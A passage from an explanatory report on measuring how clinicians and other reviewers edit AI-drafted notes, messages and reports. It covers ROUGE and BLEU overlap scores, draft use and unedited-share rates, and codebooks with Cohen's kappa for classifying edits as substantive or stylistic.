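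Word order does not affect either score. "Stop aspirin and continue metoprolol" and "Stop metoprolol and continue aspirin" contain the same words, so both scores are 100%, although a patient who followed the wrong version would stop the wrong drug. Ignoring word order is useful when a clinician moves a paragraph without changing it, because the move does not lower the score. Overlap scores also count coincidental matches. Two unrelated notes will share words such as "the", "patient" and "no", so if a clinician discards the draft and writes a new note, the score will still be above zero.

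Other versions of ROUGE take some account of word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. At KidsAbility, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L were somewhat lower than ROUGE-1, and the researchers suggested that most changes might involve word order and sentence structure. The ROUGE-2 result is weak support for this, because replacing a single word breaks two pairs. Changing the metoprolol dose keeps the word order the same but lowers ROUGE-1 to 80% and ROUGE-2 to 50%. ROUGE-L is better evidence, because in this example it is 80%, the same as ROUGE-1.

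A reviewer might have chosen the same words without the draft, so high overlap does not show that the draft influenced the reviewer. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* addressed this by collecting a manual note and an AI-assisted note from each clinician, then using ROUGE-L to test whether the assisted note was closer to the AI's draft or to the manual note. Hospitals rarely have a manual note for the same visit, so they can't easily repeat this comparison in routine use.

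### Whether overlap tracks errors

Guo and colleagues point out that overlap metrics give a single score for the whole note without showing what content changed. That score could still be useful if it rose and fell with the number of errors. Two studies tested this, and both found that overlap tracked omissions better than false statements.

In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, they corrected five notes and listed the incorrect statements and omissions. AI models older and weaker than current ones had written four of the notes, and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth.

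The researchers compared each note with the corrected version, the consulting doctor's note and the evaluator's own notes, then averaged the scores. Notes with lower ROUGE-1 scores tended to have more errors, with a correlation of 0.56 for omissions and 0.38 for incorrect statements. For BLEU, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.45. Longer notes contain more statements that could be wrong, and the number of sentences in a note correlated more strongly with incorrect statements (0.52) than either score did.

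The comparison with the corrected version is the closest to comparing a real draft with its final version. For these pairs, Moramarco and colleagues reported correlations with editing time but not with errors. ROUGE-1 and word error rate (the UC Davis vendor's formula without the "1 minus") both had a correlation of 0.63 with editing time, while character-level edit distance had a higher correlation of 0.78. Editing time was more closely related to omissions than to incorrect statements, perhaps because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one.

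Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, found a similar difference when they used BLEU and ROUGE-L to compare reports on three-dimensional dental scans with expert references. Higher overlap correlated more strongly with fewer omissions (0.45 to 0.48 in absolute value) than with fewer incorrect statements (0.32 to 0.36).

Wu and colleagues' results show that word overlap can overstate a report's quality. The AI's unedited reports had a ROUGE-L score of 0.47 against expert references, compared with 0.41 for reports by radiologists with intermediate experience. But radiologists who rated the reports for clinical use preferred the intermediate radiologists' work. Wu and colleagues suggest that the AI's template-like phrasing raised its overlap without making its findings more accurate. When radiologists edited the AI's drafts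 instead of writing from scratch, their reports had higher overlap and fewer omissions, but incorrect statements became more common in some dental specialties.

Reviewers also edit notes written by other doctors. The general practitioners in the 2022 study did not know that a doctor had written one of the five notes. They spent an average of 96.5 seconds reading and correcting it, compared with 136.4 seconds for an AI-written note, and marked an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the doctor's note. A senior clinician reviewed two of these notes and found nothing wrong with one of them. The general practitioners had marked conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred but the patient had not mentioned. Even a draft as good as a doctor's own note is therefore unlikely to have 100% of its text retained.

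## The share of drafts used and the share sent unedited

Many hospitals count drafts instead of measuring how much text clinicians changed. The draft use rate is the percentage of available drafts that the reviewer chose to start from. The unedited share is the percentage of drafts signed or sent with no change. Both can vary several-fold depending on which drafts the analyst includes in the denominator.

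### Counting drafts from generation to sending

Most published counts come from patient messages, because the record system logs whether the clinician clicked to start from the draft or from a blank reply. A dashboard can count drafts at five points:

1. The software generates a draft.
2. A clinician opens the message and sees the draft.
3. The clinician starts a reply from the draft.
4. The clinician sends it after light edits.
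5. The clinician sends it unchanged.

The first three counts come from system logs. The last two require a draft-final pair, and many dashboards stop before them.

*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the whole sequence for 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin, who received GPT-4 drafts between April and December 2023. The researchers compared each draft with the sent message using a variant of edit distance that also counts swapping two neighbouring characters as one edit. They converted the result to a similarity score from 0 to 1 and classed a draft as "nearly identical" to the sent message if it scored at least 0.975, and "similar" if it scored at least 0.6666.

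| Drafts | Number | Share of all drafts | Share of drafts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 7,605 | 100% | – |
| Used for a reply | 1,327 | 17.4% | 100% |
| Similar or closer | 704 | 9.3% | 53% |
| Nearly identical or identical | 202 | 2.7% | 15% |
| Identical | 18 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

UW Health could accurately report that physicians sent 2.7% of all drafts with little or no editing, or 15% of the drafts they used. The table also shows that drafts counted as "used" could differ substantially from the messages physicians sent. In 623 cases, nearly half of the drafts used, the two were less than two-thirds similar.

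The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. At the end of August 2023, UW Health changed its prompt, the model's instructions for writing drafts. Physicians used 778 of 3,882 drafts before the change and 549 of 3,723 after it. The number they sent with little or no editing fell from 114 to 88. As a share of all drafts, this was a fall from 2.9% to 2.4%, but as a share of the drafts physicians used, it was a rise from 14.7% to 16.0%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but anyone who saw only the second pair of percentages would think physicians were accepting more of the AI's work.

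Ambient scribes raise the same problem, and clinicians can also abandon a drafted note before signing it. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose that vendors who report how much text clinicians keep should also report the share of generated drafts that clinicians saw and the share of those that they signed. Otherwise, a vendor could show clinicians only its best drafts, and the figures would omit the drafts that clinicians abandoned.

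Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex, which sells an ambient scribe. They report that clinicians saw every draft and kept 97.99% of the drafted text across more than a million signed notes. But they withhold the share of drafts that clinicians signed, and they acknowledge that this makes the 97.99% figure only partly auditable.

The unedited share also depends on whether drafts are counted by section or by note, because one note can contain several drafted sections. If a clinician inserts a drafted history and plan and corrects only the plan, the unedited share is 50% by section and 0% by note.

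### Draft use rates in messaging pilots

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the early live deployments. In Stanford's pilot, one of the first, the mean use rate was 20%, and no change was found in the time clinicians spent reading messages or writing replies. The Colorado deployment described in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) had a use rate of 12% across 21,323 drafts. These pilots used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so their rates are a poor guide to what clinicians would do with drafts today.

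Stanford's 20% is an average of individual clinicians' rates, so it can differ from the share of all drafts used. If one clinician uses 8 of 10 drafts and another uses 10 of 90, the average of their two rates is 46%, but together they use 18% of the drafts.

A larger study followed more than 55,000 patient messages at NYU Langone Health from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff started from the draft in 19.4% of cases where the system showed them one, and use rose modestly as the hospital improved its prompts. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, but the time staff spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the saving.

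NYU's denominator leaves out messages for which no draft appeared. That is reasonable for judging the drafts, but the resulting share overstates how much of the hospital's correspondence began with AI. If drafts had appeared for only half of the messages, staff would have started from a draft when answering about 10% of all messages.

Use also depends on who receives the drafts. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covers a pilot with 323 staff in 13 specialties, where the mean use rate was 43% for clinicians and 33% for scheduling staff. Despite their higher use rate, clinicians saved an average of 3 seconds per message when they used a draft, compared with 23 seconds for support staff.

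At UW Health, the rate rose to 35.8% (920 of 2,573 drafts) after the hospital added 17 nurses to the original group and gave more training. The nurses used the existing prompt, so the increase probably came more from the users and the training than from better drafts. A dashboard that combines all roles would not show this.

### The Dutch hospital study

The study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that a use rate can differ greatly from the share of replies that contain much AI text. It took place at the University Medical Center Groningen from March to June 2024 and covered 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties. Clinicians had to open a draft as a reply before they could send it to the patient.

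Clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58%). But the researchers realised that some might have clicked the wrong button, or deleted nearly everything and begun again. So they counted the replies whose draft and sent message had a BLEU-1 score of at least 0.1, which they treated as a match of at least 10% of the words. There were 227 such replies, which is 43% of those that started from the draft and 25% of all replies.

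The table gives medians for each group. "Before replying" is the time between the clinician last opening the message and starting the reply, and "writing" is the time between starting the reply and sending it.

| Reply | Number | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 | Before replying | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started blank | 390 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from draft, match under 10% | 302 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
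| Started from draft, match of 10% or more | 227 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept a material part of the draft wrote faster than those who started with a blank reply, but they took longer to begin, presumably because they had to read the draft. Their total time was only 4 seconds shorter, which was not a statistically significant difference. The replies in the middle row took the longest to write. All 302 count as successes in the draft use rate, although the clinicians apparently discarded most of what the AI had written.

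The estimate of 25% may be too low because it depends on the puzzling BLEU-1 scores. If those scores are wrong, some of the 302 replies in the middle row belong in the bottom one. The comparison of times is also limited because clinicians chose when to use the draft and may have started with a blank reply for different kinds of messages.

Specialties differed widely, and their order depends on the measure. The last column below combines the first two.

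| Specialty | Started from draft | Of those, match of 10% or more | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 100% | 41% | 41% |
| Neurology | 95% | 63% | 60% |
| Gynaecology | 69% | 27% | 19% |
| Nephrology | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Oncology | 21% | 53% | 11% |

Gynaecologists started from the draft much more often than nephrologists, but a smaller share of their replies kept a material part of it. Orthopaedic surgeons used the draft every time, though they sent only 27 replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues label the middle column as using the "majority" of the draft, but the threshold is a tenth, so a reader who took the label literally would greatly overestimate how much AI text reached patients.

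All the specialties had the same prompts, and the researchers suggest that these may have suited some kinds of question better than others. They did not ask clinicians why they used or rejected drafts, or report how many drafts clinicians sent unchanged.

### How many drafts go out unchanged

Published studies rarely report the share of drafts sent without any edits. *For the record* notes that measures of editing burden are uncommon for ambient scribes. The review of secure messaging by Guo and colleagues found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them, which is consistent with the 18 unchanged messages at UW Health. Physicians at UC Davis left a higher share of visit notes unedited, 14.9% of those with edit data, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

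*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the UC Irvine team's analysis of ambient notes, which found that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing and edited the assessment and plan most intensively. The summary gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether Irvine's unedited share is close to UC Davis's.

Another Irvine study, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), grouped 207 clinicians by how much they edited. Four made almost no changes, and all of their sections fell into the zero-change category. Among the 28 heaviest editors, 1.7% of sections were in that category. A single unedited share for all the clinicians would hide both extremes. The study focused on lay and clinical terms, so some zero-change sections may contain other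 edits.

Clinicians may edit drafts at work that they would accept unedited in a test. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes a study in which 58% of GPT-4's replies to patients were acceptable without editing. Of the drafts they used, the physicians at UW Health sent only 1.4% unchanged. The messages were different, but preference may also explain part of the gap, because a doctor may want to reword a sentence that is already acceptable. In the Mass General Brigham study, 7% of replies were also judged unsafe if left unedited, so a hospital should not aim for an unedited share of 100%.

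### Clinicians choose which drafts to use

Clinicians tend to discard poor drafts, so the drafts they use are better than average. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, using 1,570 drafts written at Stanford between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians had used 132 of them (8.4%). A language model checked every draft for errors, using similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them as context. It flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft.

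The model made many mistakes in checking the drafts. A physician who checked 100 of them found errors in 57, while the model found errors in 36, and the two agreed on the exact set of errors in only half. The physician was more likely than the model to object to clinical reasoning and less likely to object to the writing. The overall gap between used and discarded drafts is large, but the error counts are unreliable.

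The types of error also differed. Used drafts were less likely to answer the patient's question incompletely, contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name. These problems are easy to see when deciding whether to use a draft. A few subtler errors, such as failing to tell the patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in used drafts. Chen and colleagues had expected reviewers to miss such errors, but their evidence is weak because the largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132.

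Reviewers consider style as well as errors when deciding whether to use a draft. At NYU Langone, staff preferred drafts that were shorter, more readable and more informative. Physicians favoured concise, neutral text, while support staff were more open to a warmer tone. A department may therefore have a low use rate because its staff dislike how the drafts sound.

The unedited share can rise without any improvement in the drafts if clinicians become more selective about which ones they use. Suppose the software writes 100 drafts a month, and 20 of them need no changes. In January, clinicians start from 50 drafts, including those 20, which they send unedited. The unedited share of the drafts they use is 40%. By June they have lost patience with the software and start from only the 25 drafts that look best at a glance. These again include 20 that need no changes and are sent unedited, so the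 share is now 80%.

The reverse can happen when a hospital persuades reluctant staff to try the drafts. Staff then use and edit more of the mediocre drafts, so the unedited share falls even if the software saves more work in total. Reporting the number of drafts at every stage makes both patterns visible.

Clinicians who use ambient scribes can choose which drafted sections to use. After interviewing 30 clinicians at UC Irvine, Guo and colleagues concluded that the clinicians often either edited heavily or used only the sections they considered more reliable. If a psychiatrist stops inserting the drafted assessment and plan because it is usually wrong, the data no longer include edits to that section, so the software's failure at the hardest part of the note raises the unedited share.

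### A comma and a dose count the same

The unedited share treats all edited drafts alike, whether the clinician added a comma, halved the metoprolol dose, or rewrote the whole draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes a researcher's guess that drafts help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The unedited share does not show whether an edited draft falls below that threshold.

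An example reply from the Dutch study contains both kinds of change. A patient had asked about sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The clinician advised waiting four weeks, explained what would happen if the test result was high, and added "Get well soon." The reply would have counted as edited even if the clinician had added only the good wishes.

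Adding a category for light edits does not solve this. At UW Health, a sent message could differ from its draft by about 10 characters in 400 and still count as nearly identical. Halving the metoprolol dose means changing two characters, so a draft with a serious medication error could count as nearly identical to the corrected message.

Editing a document does not necessarily improve it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed notes and patient messages that an AI system had drafted after simulated consultations. They accepted the messages, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, and they often edited the notes, mainly to shorten and refine them. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and management plans. An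 acceptance rate that includes edited drafts, like the 93.3% here, will usually be much higher than the share sent unedited.

### Greetings, signatures and placeholders

Automatic text can push the unedited share to zero. If the record system adds "Kind regards, Dr Patel" when the clinician clicks send, an exact comparison will find a difference between every draft and its sent version, even when the clinician typed nothing. The same happens if the system replaces a generic greeting with the patient's name or converts the draft's line breaks. At Knowtex, edits that only changed formatting affected just 2.3% of the drafted text, but a single such edit removes a note from the unedited count.

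Analysts can avoid most of this by saving the draft as it appears in the reply window, after the system has added its standard text, and comparing that version with the sent message. Otherwise, they can strip out the standard text, as they would before calculating edit distance. They should report the share sent unedited both before and after this cleanup, since a large gap shows that software is making many of the apparent edits.

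Police reports have a similar problem, because an officer who fills in one of Draft One's placeholders or deletes a planted absurd sentence has edited the draft, even if they read nothing else. An unedited share near zero may therefore show only that officers made these edits.

### Sudden changes and reviewers who stop editing

The unedited share is more useful for comparing a department or a reviewer with their own past. If clinicians leave about 15% of notes unchanged every week, and the figure drops to 2% the day after a software update, something has probably gone wrong. The update may have made the drafts worse, or it may have added a new footer that the comparison counts as an edit. Reading a few drafts alongside their final versions should show which. The draft use rate can be used the same way, as long as the analyst checks whether new staff have joined.

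The measure can also identify a reviewer who has stopped editing. Suppose a physician usually leaves 15% of notes unchanged, and each note is independent of the others. The chance that any particular five notes in a row are all unedited is 0.15 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 13,000. For a physician who usually leaves 70% unchanged, it is about 1 in 6. A hospital that flagged every physician after five unedited notes in a row would therefore often flag the second physician for normal behavior.

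A run of unedited notes may only reflect a clinic day full of routine follow-up visits, so a supervisor would need to compare some of the notes with the recordings to find out whether the physician had missed anything. The alarm will also never trigger for a physician who has stopped reading the drafts but still adds a standard closing line to each one.

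## Having people classify edits as substantive or stylistic

Some researchers have people read and label each edit, because edit distance and overlap scores don't show which changes matter. A person can see that halving a metoprolol dose matters more than rewording the sentence. But the results depend on how the researchers divide the changes into edits, which labels they offer, and how often two people choose the same label.

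### Grouping changes into edit units

A diff marks individual words, which often can't be classified on their own. Someone who sees only that "50" became "25" cannot tell whether these are doses, ages or room numbers. Researchers therefore group the marked words into edit units and classify each unit.

In their content analysis of notes at UC Irvine, Guo and colleagues defined an edit unit as the smallest run of whole sentences that contains a marked change and any changes next to it. This grouped 1,804 word-level changes into 713 units, or about 2.5 changes per unit. A unit can match one drafted sentence with one final sentence, or with several if the clinician split it.

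*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) treats everything a clinician changed for a single reason as one "atomic edit", even if the changes are in different parts of the note.

Suppose a draft reads "Continue metoprolol 50 mg daily for hypertension" and the clinician changes it to "Continue metoprolol 25 mg daily for HTN". Under the Irvine definition, this is one unit with two labels, medication and abbreviation, so 100% of edits concern medication. Under the other definition, it is two edits, so 50% do. If the clinician also corrects the dose in a summary at the top of the note, that adds a second unit under the Irvine definition but no new edit under the other, because the reason is the same.

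Grouping edits by reason is closer to how a reviewer thinks, but someone has to guess the reason from the text. Grouping by sentence needs less guesswork, but it can turn a rewritten paragraph into one unit with half a dozen labels. The unit also affects how an edit is classified. *Re3* (2024), a general scheme for classifying revisions, gives the example of extending a sentence, which is an addition if the analyst works with phrases but a modification if the analyst works with sentences.

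### Writing a codebook and training coders

A codebook lists the labels, or codes, with a definition and examples of each. Researchers can take the codes from earlier work or develop them from the edits. At Irvine, two researchers independently read edits and drafted codes for them. They found no new kinds of edit after about 70 notes.

Seven PhD students and one student on a joint medical and research degree then tested the draft codebook. They all coded the same edit units, compared their answers and rewrote the definitions that had caused confusion. They repeated this until the same ambiguities stopped coming up. The researchers also hid the names of the two scribe vendors so that a coder's opinion of a product could not affect the labels.

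In the main round, each coder worked in a separate spreadsheet and marked each of 11 codes as present or absent for every unit. Working alone matters because coders who can see each other's answers will agree more often.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If most edits are stylistic, two coders who label them carelessly will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

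κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of edits on which the coders agreed. Pe is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance.

In this invented example, two coders label the same 100 edits.

| | Coder B: substantive | Coder B: stylistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: substantive** | 20 | 10 |
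| **Coder A: stylistic** | 10 | 60 |

The two coders agreed on 80 of the 100 edits, so the observed agreement (Po) is 0.80. Each coder called 30% of the edits substantive. By chance, both would choose "substantive" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "stylistic" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the expected agreement (Pe) is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

Kappa falls when one label is rare. If the coders had agreed on 5 substantive and 75 stylistic edits, and again disagreed on 20, they would still have agreed on 80%. But each would have called only 15% of edits substantive. That would have raised Pe to 0.745 and lowered kappa to 0.22.

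Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one label is much more common than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether the points in human peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa was only 0.12 because they considered most of the points correct. A study of edits should report raw agreement, kappa, and the number of edits that received each label.

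Guo and colleagues calculated kappa for each code and each of the 28 possible pairs among the eight coders, averaged across the codes, and then averaged across the pairs. The result was 0.568, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. All 11 codes had equal weight, so a code that applied to 22 units affected the average as much as one that applied to 285. The average does not show which codes the coders found hard to apply.

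Finally, coders have to settle their disagreements. The Irvine team discussed each one until they agreed. Jeong and colleagues took a majority vote of three, which is quicker but can overrule a coder who noticed something the other two missed. Whichever method researchers use, they should calculate kappa from the labels coders chose before any discussion, since discussion can make everyone agree.

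### What the Irvine coders found

| Code | Edit units (of 713) | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 285 | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% | "Cramping" to "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 195 | 27.3% | "one pump" to "500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 185 | 25.9% | "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 135 | 18.9% | An earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
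| Social context | 127 | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Name and demographics | 63 | 8.8% | Misspelled name corrected |
| Lay or technical wording | 51 | 7.2% | "pain" to "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 32 | 4.5% | "right arm" to "R arm" |
| Certainty | 29 | 4.1% | "due to" to "likely due to" |
| Politeness and rapport | 22 | 3.1% | "It was a pleasure to see" the patient added |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the average unit had 1.9 codes. Codes for clinical content were much more common than codes for style, but a code records only what an edit touches, not whether the draft was wrong or whether the change mattered.

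The medication code, for example, covers drug names as well as doses. It applies when a clinician replaces "one pump" with "500 mg" or "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name for the same antidepressant. The 27.3% is therefore not a rate of medication errors. Similarly, a clinician who deletes "EEG not done" may be removing a false statement or an unnecessary one.

The codebook may make style edits look rarer than they were. Seven of its codes are for clinical content and four are for wording and style, but none is for moving a passage, turning a paragraph into a list or cutting repetition. Clinicians made these edits so often that Guo and colleagues made them one of the study's five themes.

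Comparing vendors is also difficult. Medication edits appeared in 32.2% of one vendor's units and 22.1% of the other's. But the first vendor's sample contained 87 assessment and plan sections, where doctors set out treatment, and the second's contained 48. The gap may come from this mix of sections rather than the quality of the software. The researchers did not design the study to compare vendors.

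The sample contained only edited notes, so the table does not show what share of all notes clinicians edited.

### The three-axis taxonomy

Jeong and colleagues classify each edit in three ways instead of by topic. They developed their scheme from earlier studies and from edits to the assessment and plan in 30,000 US visits across more than 50 specialties between 2023 and 2026. Several of them work for Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe, and they wanted to know which edits were suitable for training a model.

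| Axis | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Clinical: changes clinical content | Non-clinical: changes only format, organisation or style |
| Support | Grounded: information given to the model supports the change | Ungrounded: it does not |
| Preference | Global: most clinicians would make the change | Personal: the change reflects local or individual taste |

The support axis applies only to clinical edits, which the researchers divide into five subtypes:

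- correcting a factual error
- adding something the draft left out
- cutting accurate but unnecessary detail
- making a statement more specific, such as changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin"
- making a statement more or less certain

The axes are separate because an edit can change clinical content and still be a matter of taste. For example, one doctor may cut a true but minor detail that another would keep.

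To test the content and preference axes, the researchers had nurse practitioners with hospital experience classify 25 edits, with three people judging each one. All three agreed on whether the edit was clinical in 84% of cases, and on whether it was global or personal in 64%. If they had chosen between the two labels at random, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. For the support axis, the researchers used an existing dataset in which clinicians had checked statements in discharge summaries against the patients' earlier notes. Those clinicians were unanimous on about 64% of the statements.

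These figures come from small samples, and the nurse practitioners judged edits simulated by a language model. The order of the first two is still plausible, because a nurse practitioner can decide whether an edit changes clinical content just by reading it, but has to predict what other clinicians would do to decide whether it is personal.

### Edits that add information the model never had

Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. For example, a clinician might add a test result that arrived after the visit or something a colleague mentioned in the corridor, neither of which could have been included by an ambient scribe that records only the conversation. These edits can be highly substantive, but they do not correct a mistake by the model.

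A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes and found the model was right in 80% of cases. Multiplying these percentages gives the estimate of 45.6%. With only 20 notes reviewed, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The true share could also be higher because the calculation leaves out any ungrounded edits in notes the model did not flag.

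The 45% is a share of notes, not edits. A note counts toward it even if only one of its ten edits is ungrounded, so the share of individual edits that add outside information could be much lower.

Even a grounded edit may not correct an error. For example, a clinician may delete an accurate account of how the patient travelled to the clinic because they do not want the detail.

Reviewers also adapt accurate text to local conditions. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery, some of them by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and one of the doctors' main edits was to adapt generic answers to Indian practice and their patients' expectations. A coder would rightly call many such edits substantive, but counting them as errors would understate the model's accuracy.

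### "Due to" and "likely due to"

Whether an edit counts as substantive or stylistic can depend on the codebook. The Irvine content analysis classifies a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as language and style, while Jeong and colleagues count a change in certainty as clinical. Moving the certainty code out of the Irvine style category would have little effect on the overall totals, because the code applied to only 29 units, but it would cut that category from 7.2% to 3.1% of units.

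The edit is hard to place even within the three-axis scheme. The guide for the nurse practitioners lists changes in confidence as an example of a clinical edit, but it also mentions hedging as one way a clinician might express "the same clinical content" differently. A coder could reasonably label the edit personal and either clinical or non-clinical.

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine in early 2026, who gave several reasons for such edits. One primary care clinician said they could not write that a patient's neuropathy, or nerve damage, was due to diabetes, because there are always other possible causes. A specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Another clinician complained that the AI turned a spoken "possibly" into a definite statement.

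The same edit can restore a word that the AI dropped, make the claim fit the evidence, or protect the doctor from a lawsuit. Only the first corrects a transcription or summarising error, and a coder who has the two texts but not the recording cannot tell when an edit does this.

Billing also affects what clinicians write. An oncologist described having to list everything covered in a consent discussion to bill for it. A neurosurgeon said insurers may approve an operation only if the note shows a certain number of weeks of physical therapy. If the surgeon adds "six weeks of physical therapy" to a draft, a coder classifying the edit will see a change to the patient's treatment history, although the surgeon made it to satisfy the insurer. The edit is still substantive, because the patient may not get the operation without it.

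Of the 30 clinicians, 26 mentioned editing to make notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned coding, legal or evidentiary reasons, and 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These figures count people rather than edits, and the clinicians were mostly frequent users at one institution. Still, they suggest that style may be a larger part of editing than the 11 codes indicate.

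Coders' labels can also help measure whether edits make a text more or less certain. For *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, three researchers labelled 536 words and phrases as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders, was 0.72. A program then used the labels to score clinicians' edits, which made the text less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516.

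Labelling words out of context is easier than judging whole edits, but it can mislead. The second most common swap in that study was from "or" to "if" (45 times). Both words were on the list of hedging terms, but in many sentences swapping them would have nothing to do with a doctor's confidence.

### Changes to obligations in legal text

There appears to be no published study in which coders classify lawyers' edits to AI drafts by significance. The closest schemes classify revisions to other documents that impose obligations.

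*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, the policies in which they promise to test their models and limit their risks. Its codebook counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things. The invented examples in this table show how the scheme could apply to contracts.

| What changes | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "all late payments" | "late payments over $500" |
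| Threshold or trigger | "after 90 days" | "after 30 days" |
| Actor | "an independent auditor" | "the lender" |
| Strength of obligation | "must notify" | "may notify" |
| Disclosure | "publish the results" | "keep the results on file" |
| Consequence | "will refund the fee" | "will review the fee" |

Zhu rates strength of obligation on a scale that runs from "must" and "will" through "intend to" and "may" to "recommend". In the codebook, deleting an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the list sets the scope of the promise, but not if it begins with "for example", because the rule still applies without the item.

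Rewording at the same strength, reorganisation, typographical corrections and updated cross-references do not count as material. Changes to cross-references need care, because a coder who dismissed the Thai bankruptcy amendment discussed earlier as a mere update would miss a change in the law.

Zhu was the only person who coded the frameworks by hand, and language models were used to check reliability. When models recoded 249 disputed commitments, they agreed with the existing codes in 93% of cases on whether a change was material. But agreement corrected for chance was only 0.43, because nearly all the changes were material.

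Coders may also need to record which party an edit benefits. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether language models can find altered contract terms, includes a loan clause that originally gives the borrower at least 90 days before a late payment counts as a default. The altered version lets the lender declare a default after 30 days. This strengthens the lender's position and weakens the borrower's, so the label "stronger" or "weaker" is ambiguous unless the coder names the party.

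In *DOCKET* (2026), a study of US federal regulations, a language model sorted 12,812 changes between proposed and final rules into 14 categories, such as an added exception, a longer deadline or weaker enforcement. Its instructions were to classify every change from the perspective of the businesses and people that the rule regulates. A law firm could similarly classify every edit from its client's perspective.

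### Police reports and Axon's categories

In a police report, the most important edits affect what a prosecutor can prove. Changing "he walked in" to "he forced the door" could support a more serious charge, and changing who held a knife could put the wrong person on trial. Edits about whether someone agreed to a search, or about the order of events, could decide whether a court admits the evidence.

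Axon uses broader categories in the edit-analysis project described earlier. The company lists three kinds of added content:

- physical evidence and lists of items, such as stolen property and vehicle descriptions
- statements by witnesses and suspects, and who was involved
- procedural, legal and case details, such as charges, court dates and earlier offences

Like the Irvine codes, these categories describe the topic of an edit. They don't distinguish between facts the officer added because nobody said them aloud and facts the officer corrected because the software got them wrong. They also don't identify edits that bear on an element of the offence, which is a fact the prosecutor has to prove.

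Removing personal information from the summaries protects privacy but could hide a serious correction. In the company's example, a sentence in which a woman identifies a man by name becomes "[NAME] identified the male as [NAME]". If the draft had confused the suspect with the witness and the officer had swapped their names, the redacted sentence would look the same before and after the correction.

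The later Axon project on agencies' preferred style keeps a rule only if the pattern appears in more than 60% of an agency's pairs of drafts and reports, partly to keep details of individual cases out of the rules. The threshold is a reasonable privacy filter, but frequent edits aren't always stylistic. If the software regularly wrote "admitted" where suspects had only said something, most officers might change it to "stated". The edit would look like a preference for one verb, but it would correct a claim that the suspect had confessed.

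### Recording significance, correctness and source separately

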